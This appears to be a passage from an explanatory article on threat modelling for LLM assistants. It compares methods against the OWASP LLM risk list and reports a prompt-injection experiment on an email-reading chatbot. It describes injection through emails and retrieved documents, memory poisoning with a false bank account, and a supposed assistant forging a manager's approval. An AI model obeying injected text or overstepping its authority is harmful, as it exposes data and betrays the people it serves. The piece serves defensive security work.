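|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
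| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive agency | 3 | No | No | No |
| Supply chain | 4 | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing) | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misinformation | 7 | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | 8, as hidden context exposure | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
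| Improper output handling | 10 | No | No | No |

The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection in a system whose main job is to read strangers' emails, although it included several attacks from older machine learning research, such as inputs that mislead a classifier. Adding AI threats to STRIDE is therefore not enough if the list leaves out the most important one, in this case prompt injection.

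Five of the nine relevant categories were not covered by any of the methods. Excessive agency, one of the five, now looks like a more serious gap because it has since risen to third place in the 2026 list. The supply-chain gap also matters for this company because it relies on outside providers for its models and software.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods after reading a report on the results. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about how much effort regular use would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another asked for templates and a link to the team's ticketing system. The developers had not used the methods themselves, so the survey is weak evidence of whether they would keep using one.

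The test covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP categories. The scoring was also rough, because a method received credit for a category even if it missed the worst threat in it. The test did not include ASTRIDE, PHANTOM-B, MAESTRO or ATFAA.

More importantly, the study did not compare the three methods with an analyst using plain STRIDE and the OWASP list, who would by definition have had all ten categories to consider. The study is good evidence that a specialised method can leave large gaps, but it can't show whether any of the three is better than an ordinary method used with an up-to-date catalogue.

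### A fall from 80% to 15%

A threat model should also lead to a safer system. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested this with a chatbot running on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails, which they identified in their analysis as a likely route for prompt injection.

They wrote 50 attacks, ten for each of five techniques, and ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced forbidden content. They then removed formatting code from retrieved documents, put the emails between tags that marked them as data, and ran the attacks again. The overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and the rate for injections in retrieved documents fell from 75% to 10%.

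With only 50 different attacks, the true rate for similar attacks after the changes could plausibly be between about 8% and 27%. Even 27% is far below 80%, so the changes clearly helped against these attacks.

The test is much weaker evidence for the framework. Tagging outside text is a common precaution that a team might have taken without any threat model. No second team tried to secure the same chatbot by another method. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past Spotlighting, a defence that also marks outside text. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did not report whether the changes made the chatbot less useful, and they acknowledge that results from one small sandbox test may not apply to other models or large companies.

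The way they scored the remaining risk is also questionable. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

risk = likelihood × impact

Before the changes, the injection scored 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical. Afterwards it scored 2 × 5 = 10, which is medium, although a successful attack would do just as much harm.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against multiplying likelihood by impact for systems with very many users, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day. An assistant that handled 10,000 requests a day would have the same failure about once every 100 days. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. By that standard, an injection that could leak the contract would remain a high priority after its success rate fell to 15%.

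### A revised threat model for the office assistant

A first diagram of the office assistant might show a single process connected to a mailbox, a shared folder and outgoing mail. This would hide the steps where most of the new threats arise. A revised diagram would separate the software that collects text for the context, the model, and the software that carries out the model's requests. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the diagram should show them as a separate data store.

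| Part of the system | What can go wrong | What to do about it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | A stranger's email reaches the model together with the contract | Track the source of each passage, and withdraw the sending tool once outside text is present | Put harmless test instructions in emails and shared files |
| Memory | An email plants a false bank account number, which the assistant uses weeks later | Record where each note came from, and confirm payment details with the supplier | Plant a false note in one session and look for its effects in later ones |
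| Tool permissions | The assistant can send any file the employee can read to any address | Hold messages to new addresses until the employee approves them | Call the tools directly, without the model, and try to break the rule |
| The model | The assistant forges the absent manager's approval, or gets a summary wrong | Require the manager's own login for approvals, and have staff check important terms in the contract | Set tasks that the assistant cannot finish within the rules, and compare its summaries with the originals |

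The team would keep the threats that STRIDE already finds, such as stolen passwords and improperly shared folders. It would also write down what it assumes about the model's supplier, since the team can't rule out a backdoor on its own.

The four questions can keep their wording. The first, about what the team is working on, still calls for an ordinary data-flow diagram, but with more detail. Microsoft says teams should treat the assembly of prompts as a separate security boundary. On the diagram, the team would draw a line between outsiders' emails and the model's context, even though both are inside the company's systems, and note beside each flow who can write the text it carries.

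The answers to the second question, about what can go wrong, change most. An analyst who asks only who might break in will miss an email that exploits the assistant's permitted access, a model that oversteps while carrying out its task, and an employee who trusts a wrong summary. Microsoft lists overreliance and other accidents alongside deliberate attacks, and suggests deciding early which actions a system must never take. For the office assistant, an obvious one to prohibit would be approving a contract on someone else's behalf.

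The third question, about what to do, has the same possible answers as before. For prompt injection, though, a complete fix inside the model isn't available, so the team has to limit the damage a successful attack can do. If it can't reduce that damage to an acceptable level, it should drop the feature, for example by letting the assistant draft messages but never send them.

The fourth question, whether the team did a good job, needs a different kind of evidence. Ordinary code enforces the rule on new addresses, so a test of that rule should give the same result every time. The model has to be tested repeatedly, and the result is a rate that may change when the supplier updates the model. Changes to connectors like those PromptArmor tracked could also alter the assistant's permissions, making the company's list of what it can do out of date within weeks, even if nobody at the company had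 changed a setting.
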